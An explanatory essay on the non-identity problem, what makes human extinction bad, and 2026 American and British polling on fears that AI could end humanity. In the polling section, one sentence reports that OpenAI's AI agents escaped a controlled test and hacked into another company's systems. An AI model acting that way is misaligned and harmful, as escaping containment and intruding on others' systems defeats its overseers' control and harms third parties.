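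Appealing to rights also raises a problem about parents who have no better option. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and sell it into slavery for $50,000. If they wrong the child because everyone has a right not to be born a slave, then a couple who are themselves enslaved, and can't escape, seem to wrong any child they have. Few people would accept that. One answer is that the first couple wrong their child by exploiting it, which the enslaved couple don't do. Exploitation could also explain what is wrong in Depletion, because earlier generations live better by using up resources that Ana then lacks. But if the community wasted its resources and gained nothing, it would exploit nobody, even though the waste would seem more senseless.

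Another suggestion is that "the people of 2300 will be worse off" can be true even if no individual is worse off. A headteacher can say that her pupils are taller this year without meaning that any child has grown, because she may have different pupils. This explains why it sounds natural to say that Depletion harms future generations. Parfit doubted that this solves the problem, since it doesn't identify anything we have done to Ana that would explain why the policy is wrong.

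### A wrong without a victim

Parfit rejected the premise that a policy can be wrong only if it harms somebody. In his view, an outcome in which ten billion people live at a welfare level of 40 is worse than one in which ten billion different people live at 80, even though nobody is worse off. He called this the no-difference view because it makes no moral difference whether the same people would exist in both outcomes. The view also explains why choosing lives at 60 over lives at 95 would be wrong, which the threshold account cannot explain.

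To support this view, Parfit imagined two medical programmes that would each prevent 1,000 children from being born with a disability. One would treat women who are already pregnant, so the same children would be born healthy. The other would advise women with a temporary illness to wait two months before conceiving, so they would have different, healthy children. Parfit thought the two programmes were equally worthwhile. Jeff McMahan thinks the benefits of both programmes count, but he gives more weight to benefits for particular people, so he would favour treating the pregnant women if everything else were equal.

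If we accept Parfit's answer, we need another way to judge which outcomes are better. If we simply add up everyone's quality of life, a trillion people with a quality of life of 1 is a better outcome than ten billion at 80, a result Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Judging by average quality of life avoids that result, but it implies that it is wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else is even happier. We can condemn Depletion without settling this, using the limited principle that if the same number of people will exist either way, it is better for them to have better lives. This principle doesn't address whether there should be more people or fewer.

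Parfit's answer also gives Ana no personal complaint. If she sued the estates of those who chose Depletion, the estates could admit that the policy was wrong and still deny owing her anything. The same reasoning could defeat compensation claims by descendants of enslaved people, because those descendants would almost certainly not exist if slavery had never happened. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to combine Parfit's view with one of the accounts based on rights or harm.

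David Boonin accepts all four premises and concludes that Depletion isn't wrong. He suggests that it seems wrong to us because, in ordinary life, choices that lead to people living badly nearly always make those people worse off, and we react to Depletion as if it were one of these cases. But many philosophers have thought about this difference for decades and still find Depletion wrong, so confusion is not a very convincing explanation.

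Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025) point out in *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?* that, despite his conclusion, Boonin still believes we have duties to look after the environment, because the problem's assumptions rarely hold in practice. A real policy of depletion would pollute the air that people already breathe. It would also hurt children who would have been born anyway, as the buried glass does in Heyd's example.

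### People who never exist

If a couple prepare a nursery and then decide not to have children, there is no child who is in pain, below any threshold or without something she has a right to. The accounts that treat Ana as a victim all depend on her existing at some time. On Parfit's view, we can condemn Depletion without finding a victim, so that view doesn't provide one here either. If everyone peacefully stopped having children, the people who were never born would not be victims, though their absence might still make the outcome bad.

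If never existing harmed the person who misses out, every conception would harm hundreds of millions of people, because hundreds of millions of sperm compete to fertilise an egg and each could have produced a different person. Parents could do nothing to avoid this harm.

The opposite case is a child whose life would be worse than no life at all. If a couple know that any child they conceive will live for four years in constant agony, it seems wrong to conceive one, but it seems fine for a couple not to conceive a child they know would be very happy. Jan Narveson expressed the judgement about happy children by saying that we favour "making people happy" but are "neutral" about "making happy people". McMahan later named this pair of judgements the asymmetry.

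On Harman's account, creating a child who lives in agony harms the child by putting them in a bad state, while not conceiving a happy child harms no one because that child is never in any state. The comparative definition has more trouble, because it requires comparing the agonising life with never existing. Heyd thinks this comparison makes no sense, so he denies that creating even a miserable child can harm that child. If the comparison does make sense, we can say that the miserable child would have been better off never existing. But then a happy child seems to be better off for existing, and we have to explain why the parents had no duty to provide that benefit.

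Critics of the person-affecting view, including Peter Singer and William MacAskill, argue that the asymmetry is inconsistent because it counts a child's future misery against creating the child but doesn't count future happiness in favour. Roberts replies that a loss matters only if the person exists in the outcome where the loss occurs. A miserable child's suffering therefore matters, but a happy child's loss from never being created doesn't. This reply is consistent, but it may not persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the asymmetry, since they will ask why a loss should matter only if the person exists.

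Risk also poses a problem for the asymmetry. Suppose a couple's child would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a miserable life and would otherwise have a very good one. If only the possible misery counts, the child's interests weigh against having it, however good its prospects. A defender of the asymmetry could answer that happiness can offset a risk of misery without being a reason to have children. That is closer to how most parents think, but it gives happiness a more complicated role than Narveson's slogan suggests.

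### Do people think it matters who exists?

The 2016 Zika outbreak was a real case much like Parfit's medical programmes. Zika is usually mild, but if a pregnant woman catches it, her child may have severe brain damage. Controlling mosquitoes mostly protects children who have already been conceived or would be born anyway. Contraception lets women delay pregnancy until the outbreak is over, so they have different children than they otherwise would have.

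Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2017), in *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem*, asked 93 people, nearly all of them American, which approach to Zika they would rather fund. Most preferred mosquito control, and explaining the non-identity problem to them didn't significantly change their preferences. In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (2019), the team surveyed 763 readers of Aeon, an online magazine. Before the explanation, 52% preferred mosquito repellent and 37% preferred contraception. Afterwards, the share with no preference rose from 11% to 19%, mainly because some people stopped preferring contraception.

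The readers could also explain their choices in their own words. After learning about the problem, 135 mentioned it, but 116 of these said it hadn't influenced their answer, and it was decisive for only 14. People who preferred mosquito repellent most often objected that contraception would limit women's reproductive freedom. Because people had other reasons to favour one programme, the Zika question is a poor measure of whether they care who exists.

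The survey also covered Depletion and the 14-year-old girl, with answers on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), where 4 was neutral.

| Average answer | Depletion | The 14-year-old girl |
|---|---|---|
| The choice is wrong | 2.53 | 4.05 |
| The choice harms those born as a result | 2.37 | 3.95 |
| They could blame whoever made the choice | 2.11 | 3.74 |

In both cases, the people with the harder lives could not have had better ones, so readers applying a rule about identity should have judged the cases alike. They may have judged them differently because they already had strong opinions about the environment or were reluctant to condemn a teenager.

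Parfit would say that Depletion is wrong but doesn't harm the later people on the comparative definition. The readers were slightly more confident that it was harmful than that it was wrong. Doolabh and colleagues estimate that 81% held a non-comparative view of harm in the Depletion case, and 47% in the case of the girl. But the researchers acknowledge that some readers may not have understood that the later people would otherwise never exist. This is plausible, because readers who had come across the non-identity problem before were a little less likely to say that Depletion harms anyone. Half of the readers had a graduate degree, and 550 of the 1,313 people who started the survey didn't finish it, so the results may not reflect what the public thinks.

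An experiment published in 2022 seemed to show that people care about identity when money is involved. Players received $1 and decided how much to share with a stranger. In one version, the amount they chose determined which of eleven strangers would get it. If a player gave 10 cents, the money went to the person already matched with that amount, who could never have received more. The strangers who missed out never learned about the game. Players shared 15.5% of the money in this version, compared with 23.8% in the ordinary game, and were less likely to think that giving nothing was harmful.

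Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota suspected that people gave less because there were eleven possible recipients, not because the amount they chose determined who received the money. They had 823 Americans play the ordinary game, the version in which the amount determined the recipient, and a third in which the recipient was drawn at random from eleven strangers. Average amounts did not differ significantly in the first game each person played. Across all three games, people gave 1.1 cents less than in the ordinary game when the recipient was random, and 1.4 cents less when the amount determined the recipient. The 0.3-cent difference could easily be due to chance, so the number of possible recipients seems to account for most of the small drop.

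However, the game resembles Depletion only loosely. All eleven strangers already exist, and a player may reasonably care about the ten who get nothing. Nobody's life goes badly because of the choice, and at most a dollar is at stake.

Most of the same participants also agreed that depleting resources harms future generations, and agreement was higher on a similar question asked after they had read about the non-identity problem. The paper describes the wording of the Depletion question in two opposite ways, so it is hard to know exactly what people were agreeing with. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota conclude that most people hold Parfit's no-difference view. But someone who held that view and the comparative definition of harm would say that Depletion is wrong and harms nobody. People who say it harms future generations seem closer to Harman than to Parfit. If they object to Depletion because it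 harms people like Ana, that reason does not apply when the people in question never exist.

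## If extinction leaves nobody behind, what makes it bad?

If everyone peacefully stops having children, nobody dies early, and the people who are never born are not victims. This makes it hard to say what is bad about the resulting extinction, and some philosophers think nothing is.

### The Epicurean argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death shouldn't concern us, because it isn't here while we exist, and we no longer exist once it comes. An online essay, *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, applies the same reasoning to humanity. The argument has three premises:

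- An event is bad only if it is bad for somebody.
- It can be bad for somebody only while they exist.
- Once humanity is extinct, nobody exists.

It follows that the process of dying out may be dreadful, but being extinct is not bad at all. The essayist thinks we learned to confuse the two from disaster films, which show the catastrophe but not the quiet planet afterwards. Some people object that a universe without humans would have nobody to see the beauty of Saturn's rings. The essayist replies that there would also be nobody to compare that universe with ours and find it worse.

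The usual reply to Epicurus is that death is bad because of what it takes away. A woman who dies in her sleep at 30 feels nothing, but she may lose 50 years she would have enjoyed. This reply rejects the second premise. If that premise were true, killing her painlessly would do her no harm, which hardly anyone believes.

So extinction could harm everyone it killed, even if it were instant and painless. But the reply doesn't help with peaceful extinction because, unlike the woman, who had a future to lose, people who are never born lose nothing. Someone who thinks a peaceful extinction would be bad must either reject the first premise or find something that the living, or perhaps the dead, lose when nobody comes after them.

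The essayist also points out that humans might evolve into another species or upload themselves to computers, and asks why it should matter whether creatures with our physiology still exist in millions of years. Many people who dread extinction could agree that it doesn't, because most of what they fear losing would survive if our successors still made music and fell in love. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no worthy successors. The uploading example suggests only that terminal extinction need not matter.

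### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about extinction, also distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad, for example because it kills people or makes them suffer. On further-loss views, being extinct is bad too. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

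The two kinds of view disagree most clearly about peaceful extinction. If everyone freely chose not to have children, an equivalence theorist would find nothing to regret. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

They can also disagree about how to spend money. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a war that would kill everyone, and a government could build a bunker that would let 10,000 people survive and start again. The bunker would save 100 lives on average. If vaccines would save 200 lives for the same money, an equivalence theorist should buy the vaccines. A further-loss theorist might prefer the bunker, because it could save humanity's whole future.

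Torres's third category is people who think that being extinct would be better than carrying on. The best known is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. An empty world would then have the advantage of containing no pain, and its lack of pleasure would not count against it. But if the absence of pain can be good without being good for anyone, Benatar has to explain why the absence of pleasure can't be bad without being bad for anyone. He wants people to stop having children, but he doesn't want anyone killed. He even allows that it might be right to have a few more children so that the last generation doesn't suffer too much.

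According to the asymmetry, a child's misery counts against creating the child, but its happiness doesn't count in favour. This doesn't imply that extinction would be better than a long future if happy lives can at least offset miserable ones. Without that offsetting, extinction would seem better, because any long future will include some miserable lives and nothing would count in its favour. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on his earlier argument that the asymmetry does not support giving up having children.

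### The last 1%

Parfit's second war, which kills everyone, causes only about 1% more deaths than his first, which kills 99% of people: 80 million on top of 7.92 billion. On an equivalence view, it is therefore only slightly worse, apart from any extra despair that people feel because they know they are the last. If the descendants of the first war's survivors count too, as Parfit thought, the extra loss from killing those survivors is

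80 million + (p × F × q)

where p is the chance that the survivors would have rebuilt civilisation, F is the number of people who would then have lived, and q is how good their lives would have been, compared with what a person loses by dying now.

The table assumes that the survivors would certainly have recovered (p = 1). All rows except those for deaths alone and for Sagan's estimate also assume that the population would quickly return to 8 billion and that people would live for 80 years, which means about 100 million births a year. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next 10 million years.

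| What counts, and what the future would be like | Later lives | Extra loss, compared with the first 7.92 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Only deaths count | – | 1% |
| 1% yearly risk of extinction, good lives | 10 billion | 1.3 times as great |
| 0.1% yearly risk, good lives | 100 billion | 13 times as great |
| 0.1% yearly risk, lives a tenth as good | 100 billion | 1.3 times as great |
| Sagan's 10 million years, good lives | 500 trillion | 63,000 times as great |
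| 0.1% yearly risk, lives as bad as ours are good | 100 billion | No loss but a gain |

Counting future people therefore makes extinction overwhelmingly worse than a war that nearly causes it only if the future would otherwise be long and good. Someone who accepts Parfit's reasoning but expects humanity to last only another century or so should think the last 1% of deaths matters about as much as the other 99%.

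Parfit's comparison also depends on p, the survivors' chance of recovering. If p were only 40%, the first war would destroy 60% of humanity's expected future, and killing the survivors would destroy the other 40%. The difference between peace and the first war would then be greater than the difference between the two wars, as most people say it is. Assuming that humanity would otherwise have been safe, Parfit is right only if the survivors would probably recover.

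The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks there could be far more future lives than Sagan estimated. He estimates that there could be at least 10^58 if our descendants spread through space and ran conscious minds on computers. Ord emphasises the quality of future lives as well as their number. He argues that it would be strange if a species of ape, after a few thousand years of civilisation, had already come close to the best life possible.

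With estimates as large as Bostrom's, this way of counting can justify almost anything. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^36 would save 10^22 lives on average, over a trillion times the number of people alive today. Nobody can measure a risk that precisely, so a wild guess about the distant future could outweigh a certain benefit to everyone on Earth. Nick Beckstead, who accepts Parfit's view, has argued that saving lives in rich countries is, other things being equal, more important than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to influence the long-term future.

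Judging futures by their total happiness also leads to odd conclusions about which ones are worth saving. The philosopher Owen Clifton points out in a Queen's University abstract that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia. Ten billion people with a quality of life of 90 total 900 billion, while a trillion people with barely tolerable lives, at 1, total a trillion. If only totals mattered, losing the dystopia would be worse than losing the utopia.

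A more basic objection is what the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, which holds that adding happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. Anyone who shares it can set the last part of the formula to zero. Knutzen (2023) takes a middle position in *Unfinished Business*, suggesting that we plausibly benefit people by creating them and that this may give us at least a weak reason to do so. Even a weak reason could add up to a great deal if the number of possible people is large enough.

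### Who could object to extinction?

Contractualists ask whether we could justify our actions to each person they affect, rather than comparing outcomes. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A parent could reasonably reject a principle that lets drivers speed past schools, because it would endanger their child, while keeping to the limit would only slightly inconvenience drivers.

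Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would end rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause living people pain or death.
- It would cause psychological trauma.

She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. People who are never born can't reject a principle, and neither can civilisation.

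Contractualism can therefore condemn a nuclear war, or someone who secretly makes everyone sterile, because many of the people sterilized would have wanted children. But if everyone agreed to die out and nobody suffered, the decision could be justified to everyone. If only some people chose to be childless, others might be distressed that humanity was ending. Their distress would be a weak case for a duty to have children, because anyone forced into parenthood would have a much stronger complaint.

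This seems right about individual freedom, but it leaves contractualists with little to say about the end of everything humans have built. They could reply that contractualism covers only what we owe to one another, and that an outcome can be regrettable even if nobody acted wrongly. Finneron-Burns's conclusion about wrongness would then be compatible with a further-loss view of what is bad.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) says that Finneron-Burns assumes, without enough argument, that merely possible people (those who are never born) have no claim to exist. But giving them such a claim would create a problem, because every couple would be refusing somebody's claim whether or not they conceived. Perhaps such claims exist but are so weak that almost any reason for not having a child outweighs them. They would then matter mainly when there were a great many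 of them and nobody had to give up much to satisfy them. However, contractualists usually compare individual people's complaints instead of adding them up.

### What the living lose

Humanity will die out eventually, and Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter when. If the world isn't better for containing more generations, it makes no difference whether there are ten more or ten million.

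Lenman thinks extinction matters to us for more personal reasons. People want successors who will remember them and care about their work, much as they want children to whom they can leave something they value. He regards this desire as a healthy part of an ethical life, but not an absolute demand. A couple would take it too far if they insisted on having a child who would certainly suffer terribly, and a generation could make the same mistake.

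On Lenman's view, each generation has a reason to avoid being the last, but postponing extinction only passes the loss to a later generation. If people now living delayed extinction by 500 years, they would be spared the sadness of having no successors, and people in 2526 would suffer it instead. Lenman thinks the delay would be good for us without making the world as a whole better. The people born in those 500 years might have wonderful lives, but this is an objection to Lenman only if good lives make the world better.

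Scheffler gives more weight to what the living would lose. He doesn't believe in life after death, and uses "the afterlife" to mean that other people will go on living after we die. London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* recounts his thought experiment, in which we will live out our natural lives but a meteor will destroy all human life thirty days after our own death. Scheffler predicts "profound dismay", and thinks many of our projects would stop mattering to us. A cancer researcher might see no point in working on a treatment that would take 40 years to develop.

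He predicts the same for the childless world of *The Children of Men*, where people lose interest even in immediate pleasures such as food, sex and art. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the lectures concludes that we are less egoistic than we think, because we value our own activities partly as contributions to something larger.

Scheffler offers this as a conjecture, without experimental evidence. Some people would surely go on enjoying chess, cooking and their friends, which don't depend on future generations. Even if some projects do depend on them, people could take up others and live equally good lives. They could still be sad that nobody would come after them, as a happily childless man can be sad that his family name will die with him.

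If Scheffler is right about our reactions, equivalence theorists can accept them too, because the misery of the last generation is part of going extinct. But that misery arises only if people know the end is coming, so a meteor nobody had noticed would cause none beforehand. Scheffler has another argument that doesn't depend on anyone knowing. He thinks that to value something is partly to want it to last, so anyone who values singing, jokes and family celebrations has a reason to regret a world without them. This is a loss beyond the process of going extinct, even though the argument starts from what living people value.

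Cholbi agrees that we have reason to hope others will live after us, but denies that this hope depends on the outlook Scheffler describes. He makes the same criticism of Lenman's claim that extinction can seem bad only from the standpoint of a particular generation. His argument makes the hope harder to dismiss as a quirk of people who care about leaving a legacy.

### What we might owe the dead

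In a later paper, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong the people in the past who made sacrifices for posterity. Someone who went to prison campaigning for the vote, or risked their health testing a vaccine, did so partly for later generations. If we chose to be the last generation, we would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

This works only if we can wrong the dead. Epicurus would deny that we can, but the idea is familiar from promises. If a man promises his dying sister that he will look after her dog and abandons it after the funeral, most of us think he has wronged her.

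It is less clear that our ancestors' sacrifices oblige us to continue the species. We never promised them anything, and many of their sacrifices have already done good, since millions of people have voted and avoided smallpox because of them. Someone who inherits a farm may owe it to her parents to maintain it, but she doesn't owe them grandchildren to inherit it. Past people also made sacrifices for empires and religions that we may have good reason to abandon. Knutzen doubts that obligations to the past explain why extinction is bad, and looks instead at what humanity has yet to do.

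### Unfinished business

In 1978, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett denied that possible people's happiness gives us a reason to create them. He still thought it would be a shame if the human story ended soon, because it was exciting and some of its long-term endeavours were unfinished. Knutzen tries to turn this feeling into an argument.

Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, which is a goal people can get closer to. Art probably has no such goal, since painters in 1900 were no nearer to finishing painting than the people who decorated the Lascaux caves. Knutzen says that art can have perpetuation-value, meaning it is worth continuing, but science can also have progress-value, meaning it is worth advancing towards its goal. Extinction would be bad partly because it would stop science before it reached that goal.

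Some important tasks give us no reason to prolong humanity. Feeding the hungry matters more than sending another probe into space, but nobody would be hungry if there were no people. Finding out whether there is life elsewhere does give us a reason, because somebody has to exist to look for it. Knutzen therefore thinks humanity should continue for the sake of goods such as knowledge and beauty, not justice, although justice may be more urgent while people exist.

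On this account, extinction can be bad even if humanity has no interests of its own. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. The early runners can want their team to win without believing that the team is a person or that they will live to see the win. The value of such a project also isn't just in making people happier. Many people would hope that later generations discover how all physical forces fit together, even if those generations would be equally happy without the discovery.

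Knutzen raises an objection to this. If people held up lights to form a beautiful pattern visible only from space, and nobody ever saw it and they got nothing out of it, the exercise would be pointless. Scientific progress might seem equally pointless if it made nobody's life better. Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lights, has a valuable aim and gives meaning to the lives of people who take part. That reply is fair, but it makes the project's value depend at least partly on what it does for people.

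Unlike Lenman, Knutzen has a reason to think that the timing of extinction matters impersonally. It would be worse for humanity to end a century before it understood nature than a century afterwards. But this reason would disappear once every valuable project was complete, and it would never have existed if humans hadn't started any. Knutzen accepts this, because unfinished business is meant to be only one of several reasons why extinction is bad.

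### The value of humanity itself

Frick, whom Beard and Kaczmarek also criticise, argued in 2017 that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake, because humans can reason, respond to moral demands and make music. Frick denies that we have a reason to create people simply because their lives would be good. He compares humanity to a language, which we can want to preserve without wanting as many people as possible to speak it.

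This could explain why the last 1% of deaths is special without bringing in trillions of possible people. We can replace the last part of the formula with a single value, V, for the survival of humanity:

80 million + V

For Parfit's comparison to hold, V would have to outweigh 7.84 billion deaths (7.92 billion minus 80 million), and we can't tell from the idea of final value whether it is that large.

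Final value can also conflict with people's welfare. Suppose humanity could survive for another 10,000 years only if nearly everyone lived in constant pain. If the final value of humanity's survival outweighs the suffering, we should condemn billions of people to it to preserve the species. If the suffering outweighs that value, we need to know how bad lives would have to be before preserving humanity stopped being worthwhile. A view that counts only the welfare of future people avoids this conflict because it has just one value to consider, but it brings back the difficulties with adding up lives.

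Frick could answer that humanity is worth preserving only while people can live reasonably well, just as a language isn't worth preserving if children must suffer to learn it. This makes his view more plausible, but it also makes humanity's value depend on how well people live, even if that value doesn't increase with the number of people.

### A violent extinction

These disagreements make little difference to whether a nuclear war or an engineered plague that kills everyone would be bad. Parfit, Bostrom and Ord count the deaths as bad, as well as the lost future. Finneron-Burns accepts that every victim could object to being killed. Torres, who sees no further loss in being extinct, thinks the suffering and early deaths would be reason enough to do everything we can to avoid such a catastrophe. Benatar wants humanity to end but rejects killing as a way to end it.

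If an early death harms the person who dies, a violent extinction harms nearly everyone alive at the time, whether or not an empty world would be bad. A strict Epicurean would have to say that an instant and painless extinction harmed nobody, but would not have to say this of one that left people time to suffer. The few extremists who want to kill everyone for the sake of the environment don't think extinction would be bad overall.

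## How worried is the public that AI could end humanity?

In September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried that AI could cause a catastrophe that killed everyone. The size of that majority depended on the question. Across polls that year, the share who saw AI as a threat to humanity's survival ranged from about a quarter to nearly three quarters.

### The American polls of September 2026

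The highest figure comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), in which 73% of American adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

The same poll asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human control) doing so. 52% chose humans and 33% chose agents. So some of the 73% were probably thinking more about people misusing AI, such as terrorists using it to design a virus, than about an AI turning on humanity.

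Few respondents trusted the industry to deal with the danger. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. In the poll, 91% thought it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down.

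Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk; the poll's margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. When asked about development, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits.

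CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that a larger majority worried about people misusing them. Respondents could say they worried about both dangers. Quinnipiac's respondents had to choose one, so the 33% who chose autonomous agents doesn't mean that only a third of Americans worry about them. The CBS respondents generally wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and slowing down was also the most common choice in the Quinnipiac survey.

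In the summer before these polls, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Earlier in September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%.

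In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, reported by The Straits Times, 73% worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm to society. "Serious harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, so this figure doesn't measure the same thing as the Quinnipiac figure. In the same poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing.

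In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published another poll on the same subject. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% said the pace was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". People can think AI is developing too fast without expecting it to kill anyone. A Minnesota truck driver told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

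### Why the percentages differ so much

Some of the variation comes from timing and who took part, but much of it remains among polls from the same few weeks. Besides the 73% and the 63%, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction in an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In an earlier poll, The Argument, an online magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and about a quarter thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction.

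People with the same opinion could give all these answers. If you learned that your flight had a 5% chance of crashing, you would be very concerned and call the risk high, but you wouldn't say the plane was likely to crash. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% could be among both the 73% who are concerned and the three quarters who don't think extinction is likely.

"Concerned" is especially hard to interpret because it mixes how likely people think something is with how bad they think it would be. Two people might both put the chance of AI ending humanity at 1%, but one is very concerned because everyone would die, while the other is not concerned because 1% is small. The Quinnipiac question was also easy to agree with, since it was about whether future systems *could potentially threaten* survival. A person can accept that and still doubt that AI will ever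 kill everyone.

The Express Tribune describes the Politico question as being about the risk of AI "eventually" destroying humanity, with no deadline. Someone who thinks machines will replace us in ten thousand years could sincerely call that almost certain without being worried about it. This may partly explain why 17% chose such an extreme answer, when the median American in Coleman's survey put the chance of extinction from all causes this century at 5%.

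People can also tell a pollster that a risk is likely without having to act on it. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely each of nine causes was to wipe out humanity. The share who answered at least "somewhat likely" was 70% for nuclear weapons, 67% for a world war, 62% for an act of God, 44% for AI and 25% for an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans were preparing for an alien invasion, so many respondents probably used "somewhat likely" to mean that they couldn't rule it out.

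In the poll by The Argument, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Even if all of them expected AI to cause human extinction, at least three quarters of the voters who expected this named two other issues instead. Those voters may have said they expected extinction because it was an easy answer to a question about a frightening subject, or they may have doubted that politicians could do anything about the risk.

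The choice of options affects what people seem to want done as well. The table compares two September polls.

| Poll | Strongest option | Middle option | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pause: 48% | None | 31% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until safety can be evaluated: 30% | Slow down: 47% | – |

Politico's poll didn't offer a slowdown as an option, so some of the 48% who chose a pause would probably have preferred a slowdown. The pause option also said that AI is already good enough, which might put off people who fear AI but want it to improve. At least 15% of respondents saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity but didn't choose the pause (63% minus 48%). Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that another 22% didn't know what they wanted.

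### The trend since 2023

Asking the same question more than once avoids many of these problems, because any flaw in the wording is the same each time. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. In a separate YouGov poll of 1,000 adults that month, the total was also 46%, according to 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults on 20 November, the total was 43%.

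Concern may have fallen further the next year. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey, conducted in late November and early December 2024, in which 36% of 1,110 adults were very or somewhat concerned about the same possibility. But a different firm may have run that survey, so some of the drop could be due to a different panel of respondents.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. Among conservatives, the share barely changed, going from 45% to 44%.

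Other surveys also found the parties moving apart. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, though overall confidence had hardly changed. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

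The gap is smaller on some questions. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Blaze Media notes that 17% of each group thought it almost certain. The parties differ even less on regulation. Rutgers University found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict rules for AI. When Clearer Thinking combined people's answers about 16 worries, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern.

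In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But users are not more afraid of every AI risk. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* describes Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which covered 1,221 adults in April 2026. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 46% were afraid that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it. That fear ranked third overall, behind corrupt officials and a world war. The only other AI fear in the top ten was about the economy.

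### Britain and Russia

Britons have become more likely to name AI as a potential cause of human extinction. For several years, YouGov asked them to pick up to three causes they considered most likely. According to YouGov (2023), only 5% picked robots or artificial intelligence in 2016, and the share rose by 10 percentage points in the year before the 2023 survey. The limit of three meant that respondents couldn't pick every threat. However, the question doesn't measure worry, since someone who thinks extinction almost impossible can still name its most likely cause.

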